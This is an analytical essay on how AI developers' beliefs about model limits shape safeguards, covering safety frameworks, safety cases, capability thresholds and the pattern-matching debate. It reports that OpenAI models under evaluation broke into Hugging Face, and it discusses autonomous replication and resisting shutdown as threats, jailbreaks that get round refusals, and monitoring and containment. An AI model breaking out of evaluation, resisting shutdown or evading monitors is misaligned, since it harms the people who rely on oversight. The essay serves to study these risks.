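# How beliefs about a model's limitations shape the safeguards its developers build

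## What developers believe about limits, and what counts as a safeguard

For each new model, artificial intelligence (AI) companies have to decide which dangers to test for, which protections to add and whether to release the model. Those decisions depend partly on what the company thinks the model cannot do. If a company believes its model can't help anyone build a weapon, it has little reason to pay for filters against questions about weapons. Expecting the model to make mistakes, however, is a good reason to have a person check its work. Beliefs about limits are therefore one possible cause of safeguards, but competitors, budgets and laws also affect these decisions.

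### Models, agents and safeguards

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of text. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to improve its output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A chatbot combines a model with other software, such as a chat window and web access.

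An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a browser, a memory and the ability to run commands on a computer, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts, rates agents as riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. For example, an agent may delete a file before anyone notices its mistake, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

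A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance, or the harm, of a model's misuse or misbehaviour. The most basic one is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Users get round refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts that disguise a request or break it into innocent-looking pieces, so developers add protections outside the model. Input and output filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that check requests and replies and can block either. In October 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described plans for safeguards, including a filter that would keep rescoring an answer as the model wrote it. Monitoring is slower but more thorough. Under the same plans, a cheap model might scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

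Other safeguards control where the model runs and who can reach it. Containment keeps a model under test in a closed-off environment, called a sandbox, using technical barriers such as a block on internet access to stop it from reaching outside systems. Weight security protects against theft, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without any filter or monitor. Anthropic planned to end standing access to its weights, so that an employee would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get temporary access. Staged or restricted release limits who can use the model. A developer can start with a small group, vet its customers, or offer the model only through its own servers. A developer that instead publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot recall them afterwards.

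None of these measures is dependable alone. Attacks on safeguards have become harder, but Bengio and colleagues found that they still succeeded at a relatively high rate, so developers use several layers, hoping that one catches what another misses. The mix of safeguards also changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) pairs the research stage with sandboxes, internal use with close monitoring, and public release with protection against misuse.

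### Four kinds of belief about limits

People who say that a model is limited can mean quite different things by it.

Some developers describe a model's limits in terms of how it works. They usually say that it "only matches patterns", meaning that it recombines what it has read and does not reason. People disagree about what this would imply for safety if it were true.

Some beliefs about limits concern what a model cannot do now. "It cannot help a novice make a weapon" is a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group of people the model and another group only an alternative, such as the internet. These are the beliefs that developers write into formal decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research,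 though it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult".

Believing that a model is unreliable is different from believing that it lacks an ability, since a model can be able to do a task and still fail at it one time in ten. Bengio and colleagues list invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of the systems they surveyed. They judged that existing techniques reduced the failure rate, but not enough for many high-stakes uses.

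A developer's tests describe the model it has today, and how long the results stay valid depends on how fast its models improve. To allow for this, Anthropic's first safety rules called for tests to leave a margin of a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence anyway. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. In that area, Anthropic was relying on a belief about the pace of improvement in place of a measured margin.

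Developers' beliefs about a model's limits don't fit on a single scale from "weak" to "strong", because two low opinions of a model can lead to opposite conclusions about spending on safety. A developer who thinks a model is too weak to be dangerous has a reason not to build safeguards against misuse, but one who thinks it is error-prone has a reason to add human checks, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's actions. The same belief can also ease one worry and increase another. A developer might worry less about weapons instructions that are full of mistakes, and more about an agent that makes the same number of mistakes while handling a company's accounts. Beliefs about the pace of progress matter too, since someone who thinks a model is harmless today but expects rapid progress has a reason to build filters now.

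How a developer's low opinion of its model affects its safeguards depends on which limit it has in mind and which safeguard is at issue. The use of human review also depends on what developers believe about people. Bengio and colleagues note that human reviewers tend to trust automated systems too much, and that in a chat service with millions of users, nobody could review each decision in time.

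### When inability is the argument for safety

Developers who believe a model cannot do something dangerous can formalize that belief in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Companies in several industries use safety cases to justify hazardous products. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) works out what one might look like for advanced AI. The simplest version is the inability argument: the model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, whatever it or its user tried to do. A control argument relies instead on barriers and monitoring to stop a model that might otherwise do harm. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving well even though it could do harm, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have found credible.

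To make an inability argument, testers first work out how a user, or the model itself, could cause the harm if the model were unrestricted. They then design "proxy tasks" that a model must be able to do to cause the harm in those ways. Next they train the model on those tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and check whether it still fails. A test is called a rule-out test if a model's failure on it counts as proof that the model lacks an ability.

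This depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through further training, better prompts, tools or repeated attempts. A model may fail a test only because the testers put in too little effort. Clymer and colleagues also note that it is hard to justify assuming that testers are roughly as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who will later use the model. Those people may connect it to software that the testers never thought of.

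Inability arguments stop working as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them, since the methods were relatively well established, and that developers would need other arguments as models crossed successive dangerous thresholds. The tests behind these arguments can also become saturated, meaning that models score too high for a test to show a limit or distinguish one model from the next. A developer whose rule-out test is saturated has lost its evidence of inability without gaining proof of danger. It may then adopt a precautionary safeguard, one put in place because it cannot rule the ability out. Several companies did this in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, when their testing could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

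### Stated views, private beliefs and test results

Outsiders usually know only a developer's stated view, which is what the developer or its leaders say in public about what the model can and cannot do. The private belief may be different, and outsiders cannot check. An executive might play down a danger to keep regulators away, or play up an ability to impress investors, and a company of several thousand people may hold no single belief.

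A test result records how a model performed on a given task under given conditions. Outsiders can see it when the developer publishes it or when an independent group runs the test, but someone still has to interpret it. In the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Readers could see that Anthropic had used judgement to get from the scores to the verdict, but they could not inspect that judgement.

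Even the observable part is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the public can use, and developers leave much about how they test and protect their models unpublished. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to redact its public risk reports for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety. If a report on its most capable models is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions, the company must send a fuller version to an outside reviewer. This is better than no review, but the public would still be relying on the reviewer's word.

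Anyone trying to trace developers' conduct back to their beliefs has to work with stated views and published results. If a company's statements match its safeguards, that is evidence about the statements, but it doesn't show what anyone privately thought.

### From belief to release

A developer acts on its beliefs about a model's limits by listing threats, setting a capability threshold, testing the model against it, applying safeguards and then releasing the model. Most large developers have set out these steps in a safety framework, a set of published rules that tie levels of model capability to required safeguards.

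Developers first list the threats they will test for, because nobody can test for everything. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Beliefs about limits already affect this list, since a harm that seems far beyond any model will not count as plausible. For each listed threat, the developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. Tests show, with varying clarity, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer uses the result to decide whether to release it. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, the company could release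 a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's then-unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran more tests and, two weeks later, stated in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. It said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which required stronger safeguards.

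In this case the tests changed the stated view. Developers choose what to test based on their beliefs, then revise those beliefs based on the results. But tests can only correct beliefs about threats that somebody thought worth testing. If a developer wrongly leaves an ability off the list, there is no threshold for the model to cross, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the model is in use.

### Does the first link predict the last?

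If beliefs about limits shape safeguards, a developer's stated view of those limits should help an observer predict what the developer builds and when it releases a model. But other pressures could produce the same conduct.

Competition is the most obvious reason a safeguard might weaken while the developer's opinion of its model stays the same. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and developers have written this concern into their own rules. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a careful company that paused by itself could leave the lead to developers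 with the weakest protections.

Safeguards also cost money. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead. A developer that skips such a measure may think it unnecessary or may just find it expensive, but calling it unnecessary sounds better in public.

Law is harder to separate out, because it partly grew from the companies' own rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A practice that a company adopted because of its own beliefs can then become a legal duty, which continues even if those beliefs change. Habit may also keep a practice going. Anthropic has promised to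 maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so their presence around its next model will be little evidence of how the company assessed that model.

The most informative cases would be those in which a developer's stated view changed while the market, the budget and the law did not, but such cases are rare. When OpenAI explained in August 2026 why it was strengthening its safeguards, it cited both the evidence about Astra's abilities and a security incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

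## Pattern-matching or reasoning: what the dispute implies for safety

Most beliefs about limits concern one model and one task, so a developer has to check them again with every new model. The claim that language models only recombine text, and do not reason, applies to every language model. If it were true, and implied as much about danger as some people think, a developer would have an inability argument for each one without running any tests.

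### Parrots and house cats

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), gave the claim its best-known name. They argued that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model is trained only on the forms. Its output seems coherent, in their view, because readers interpret any fluent text as if somebody meant something by it. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", based on how likely those forms are to occur together. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and "parrot" refers to repeating words without understanding them.

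Their main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that learned by predicting the next word. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Many of the resulting "reasoning models" write out many intermediate steps before they answer. People still argue about whether those steps amount to reasoning, but the 2021 description covers only part of how developers now train models.

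Yann LeCun makes a different case. He won a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning, and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. In October 2024, TechSpot reported his view that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He considered them less smart than a house cat, and called the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence "complete B.S." He thinks people overrate the models because they are used to assuming that anyone who handles language well is intelligent.

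LeCun has since left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, as a child or an animal does. He supports this approach with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news article from late November. The internet's public text comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which at three bytes each is nearly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which makes roughly the same total. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The calculation compares raw quantities of data, and each second of vision mostly repeats the one before, so it doesn't show how much a system could learn from either source. It also has little bearing on misuse, because a model could fall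 well short of human ability in general and still be very useful to someone with a particular harmful project.

### Five small kiwis

Journalists soon connected LeCun's remarks with new experiments at Apple, for example in PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which reported the experiments, defined reasoning as using logical steps to reach a goal that is new to the reasoner. The researchers started with GSM8K, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems, some of which may have been in the models' training data. To separate reasoning from memory, they replaced the names and numbers in 100 of the questions with variables, generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on them. A system that understood the method should do equally well on every version.

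Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, but the difference was small for the strongest ones. Critics also argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had used the wrong statistical test. The team kept its method but acknowledged that the drop was not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

A second change had a much larger effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each question a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models they tested.

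| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |

In one of the altered questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

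Someone who thinks models only match patterns would say this question shows it. In school problems, a phrase like "but five of them" usually comes before a subtraction, so on this view the models subtracted without understanding the sentence. Their good scores on the original problems would then reflect familiar wording, and they should fail at unfamiliar tasks, including dangerous ones. The Apple team found some further evidence for this reading. When they showed several models eight solved versions of the same question, all without the distracting clause, the stronger models did no better afterwards, though some weaker ones improved a lot.

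The other side would point out that both models got nearly everything right. They worked out Sunday's total from Friday's, kept track of three days and added correctly. Their one mistake was to assume that any number in a school problem matters, which is usually true. And o1-preview still answered more than three-quarters of the altered questions correctly, which is hard to explain if it didn't understand them at all.

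For safety, I think this disagreement matters less than who is asking. The Apple team wrote their clauses to mislead the model, whereas a person who wants help with something harmful would leave out irrelevant details, rephrase the question when the answer looks wrong, and try again. A developer would have to show that failures like the kiwi answer persist under this kind of prompting before citing them as evidence of safety.

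### Towers, rivers and output limits

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by another Apple team, moved from arithmetic to four puzzles whose difficulty could be adjusted. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

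Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each level of puzzle difficulty, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and checked every move with a simulator. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on moderately hard ones, and both scored close to zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Adding the solution method to the prompt made no real difference. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

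Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that the Apple team had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, since six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. On the Tower of Hanoi, he argued that models had cut their answers short because the full list of moves was so long, and he cited one that had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". He then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they almost always succeeded, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

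In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the tallest towers but defended their main finding. They reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could have run out of space. They also noted that their models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the computer program, they replied that standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model could write one out without understanding the problem.

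Two other groups then repeated parts of the work. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. This removed the problem of long answers, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. It had little trouble with the two-person boat puzzles that the models Apple tested had failed, and struggled mainly with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, so output limits were probably not the main cause of failure there either.

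The Apple team were right that the models of 2025 made mistakes in long, exact procedures, and Lawsen's explanation accounts for only part of this. The case for a general failure of reasoning is weaker, because the most dramatic River Crossing results came from impossible puzzles and a different model solved the solvable ones. A practical point also favours Lawsen, since someone who needs the list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi can get it by running the model's program, even if the model remembered that program from a textbook.

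### The mathematics of 2026

By late 2026, models could solve problems far harder than school arithmetic. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

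Memorised answers may partly explain a high test score, but they don't explain a solution to a problem nobody had solved before. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it the next day and found every step valid. One other mathematician had been working on a 940-page attempt, but it took a different route and by his own account was far from ready.

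The result surprised forecasters as well as sceptics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the old "stochastic parrots" label by titling his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two weeks later, introducing Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he asked fellow theorists to complete a survey on how a leading conference should adapt to a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world".

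Sceptics have not conceded, but their claims are narrower than "language models cannot reason". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little else. He argued that the AI could not have done it alone. A gifted mathematician guided it for months, Lean checked its work, and it had mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Fields such as medicine have nothing similar, so he doubts the method will carry over to them.

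Some of this looks weaker now. Marcus was writing about a proof that ran to some 250,000 pages in ordinary notation, but three days later a Lean version of only 76,000 lines appeared, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Marcus's point about checking is harder to dismiss. Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had. A model's mistakes are more likely to go undetected where no such checker exists.

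LeCun's position has changed little. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at the 2026 VivaTech conference that language models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but that he saw no path through them to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he again granted that they pass exams and handle sequences of symbols well. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes new evidence from an October study, in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero argue that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if all of this is true, language models could still be dangerous, because LeCun is describing what they would need to match people in general.

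### From pattern-matching to weaker safeguards

To get from the technical claim to a conclusion about safeguards, a developer would need something like this argument:

1. The model only matches patterns in its training data.
2. A system that only matches patterns cannot produce new dangerous results.
3. Only new results are dangerous.
4. Strong safeguards are therefore unnecessary.

People rarely state in full the argument that language models need no safeguards because they only match patterns. LeCun came close at VivaTech, where he said that language models, like the printing press, spread knowledge but do not generate any. He called anyone who would block them as dangerous a "medieval obscurantist". He was mainly objecting to restrictions on open models, and did not claim that developers need no safeguards at all.

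Whether a model "only matches patterns" depends on what counts as a pattern. If matching means finding a stored answer that closely resembles the question, the Riemann proof shows that the claim is false, since there was no answer to find. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a broader meaning, accepting that models go beyond memorising words and can search for and match more abstract steps of reasoning. This version is much harder to refute, but it rules out much less, because a mathematician who recognises that a familiar technique fits a new problem is also matching abstract steps.

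Claude contributed a large part of a new proof, so after November 2026 someone can still believe that Claude only matches patterns, or that pattern-matching cannot lead to anything new, but not both.

Marcus's objections suggest a more modest replacement claim, that models cannot produce new results without an expert to guide them and an automatic way to check their work. This would still be some comfort in fields such as biology, where checking a model's proposal may take weeks of laboratory work. It would be much less comfort in cybersecurity, where an attacker can find out within seconds whether an attack program works. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree about almost everything else here, but both think that where the ability spreads will depend on how easily results can be checked. Astra's "Critical"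 designation for cybersecurity fits that view.

The premise that only new results are dangerous is false even if the first two premises are true. A known method is enough for most people who might want to build a weapon, but they need someone to explain it at their level, tell them which of several conflicting instructions to trust, and work out why their last attempt failed. A model that had learned all of this from existing text, and could add nothing of its own, might still help a novice considerably. OpenAI's "High" threshold accounts for this by covering existing routes to severe harm.

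LeCun's comparison with the printing press supports the same point. He credits the press with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism, though it generated no knowledge itself. A technology that only spreads what people already know can evidently change a great deal. He may be right that these changes were good on the whole and that trying to prevent them was foolish. But to extend the comparison to a model that explains how to make a pathogen, he would need to show that the explanation adds little to what a person can already find, or that its benefits outweigh the harm. Researchers have to measure uplift to find that out, whatever they think about how the model works.

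Bender and colleagues, who coined the parrot label, never drew the reassuring conclusion either. They thought that a system without any understanding was dangerous partly because its text seemed so meaningful. They described how extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment message boards with fake supporters, and how a determined user could extract personal information that a model had memorised. They also foresaw people asking a model for "dangerous knowledge", though their example was tax avoidance. A user could treat the unreliable answer as clues to what was in the training data, and then search for the actual information.

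Even if true, the first three premises would be an argument only against safeguards that prevent users from getting new and dangerous results. An agent can delete the wrong files without having original ideas, so the premises are no reason to cut human approval or monitoring for mistakes.

### Where the dispute does bear on safeguards

The dispute still matters for threats that require novelty, such as a pathogen unlike any known one, or AI that makes discoveries in AI research. A developer with good evidence that its models cannot go beyond known methods in one of these fields could reasonably spend less on that threat and more on others. But the evidence would need to come from the field itself, because in mathematics a general theory about language models would have led to the wrong answer.

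The dispute also affects how testers should read their scores. If a test's questions have leaked into the training data, a model may pass by remembering the answers, and the developer may build safeguards against an ability the model lacks. Rewording the questions, as the Apple team did, is a good way to check for this. But leaked answers can only raise scores, so they give no reason to doubt a failure. A failure can instead be the result of a faulty test. Shojaee and colleagues set River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, so every model was bound to fail them. The same error in a test of weapons knowledge would have looked like proof that the model was harmless. Testers can guard against it by having a human expert complete every task first.

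The hardest problem is judging how far a result on one task carries over to another. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing, perhaps because the web has fewer worked examples of the second puzzle. If a model's abilities are this uneven, testers can't assume that it will fail a complicated task because it failed a simple one.

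In an inability argument, a model's failure on a proxy task rules out the harm only if every route to the harm requires that task. If the task is merely easier than causing the harm, failing it is much weaker evidence. It can be hard to tell which kind of task a developer has chosen. For example, a model could solve a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing a program that generates the moves, even though listing all 32,767 of them might seem necessary.

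## How safety frameworks turn a claimed limit into a decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds that describe what people could do with a model, or what it could do on its own. The frameworks mostly do not address whether models can reason.

The companies revise these rules often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in that July.

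### Choosing the threats

OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five demanding criteria. The harm must be severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The risk must also be plausible, with an identifiable chain of events leading from the model to the harm, and measurable, with tests whose results closely track the danger. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks three areas that it thinks meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

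Until April 2025 OpenAI also tracked "model autonomy". It then split this category, kept tracking the part about AI research, and moved two other parts to a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not formally track. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The other is autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. OpenAI moved these two because it judged that its threat models for them, the accounts of how the harm would come about, were not mature enough.

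This reasoning is flawed because a risk can be large and still hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list too, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. That limits what OpenAI can test, but it is little evidence of how dangerous a model's help would be. A research category also has no capability threshold, so no test score in that category automatically requires a safeguard. It is odd to leave long-range autonomy without a threshold, because OpenAI itself warned that a model with both long-range autonomy and strong hacking skills might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk.

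In OpenAI's defence, a threshold that nobody can measure would lead to arbitrary verdicts. The company also still treats long-range autonomy as a reason to require a report on safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour if the model reaches a threshold in any tracked area. Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier, replacing its replication threshold with a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It had concluded that the abilities it had described would not by themselves call for stronger protection.

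Companies with comparable models track different risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit its definition of severe harm, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic blocks high-risk cyber tasks in the model versions it releases to everyone.

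### Setting the thresholds

Once a threat is on the list, the developer has to decide how much ability is too much. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and defines them by the severe harm a model might cause without measures to prevent it. The table paraphrases the other two companies' thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
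| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in making one, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| New chemical and biological weapons | The model can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help |
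| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the policy | High: the model automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: it does this for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

These thresholds don't depend on how a model works internally. If a model that had memorised the relevant textbooks and one that worked everything out for itself helped a novice equally, either both would cross the threshold in the first row or neither would. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by arguing that its model only matches patterns.

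Both companies compare the model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If testers instead compared each model with its latest rival, every step might look small, and models could become very dangerous without any of them crossing a threshold.

Beliefs still matter, because someone has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. Anthropic admits that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will settle the question. Expectations about progress can also directly affect the decision. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic decided in November 2026, because of what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

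### Known weapons, new weapons and originality

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new weapons because they involve different people and different kinds of help. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with, say, an undergraduate science degree, and a model that only explained existing methods clearly could give them enough help. The threshold for new weapons concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. A model crosses it if it lets such a team do all the work, from design to dissemination, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and if the weapon could cause a disaster at least comparable to COVID-19.

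Originality matters again for the second threshold, which covers new weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold for known weapons, while conceding that it was hard to be sure. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. The first weakness it listed was "weak novel ideation", followed by poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and a tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

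This claim is about one model in one field, unlike the general claim that language models cannot produce anything new, and Anthropic looked for evidence in that field. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to work with language model specialists on new ways of resisting engineered pathogens. Independent experts then graded the results to test whether such teams could match leading specialists. Originality was only part of the argument. If a team needs an expert to catch the model's mistakes, the model has not replaced the expert, however inventive it is.

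An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was probably below the threshold. But it objected that the determination relied too heavily on subjective judgements, possibly from fewer than ten experts.

The wording of this threshold has changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The weapon's potential damage had to be "far beyond" that of COVID-19. On May 26 Anthropic adopted the present wording, which it said better tracked the threat. The threshold now requires less potential damage but more ability from the model, which must be able to substitute for experts rather than just help them.

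Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That would have met much of the April definition, leaving open how much damage the weapon could do. So "did not cross the threshold" can describe a different limit from one month to the next. This doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company adopted wider safeguards for the model anyway.

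### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI starts with automated tests of skills related to the threat. For each test, it sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools they have, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

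The results go to a committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. The committee also considers how reliable the tests were, so a score doesn't automatically decide the outcome. Its recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision about risk and release.

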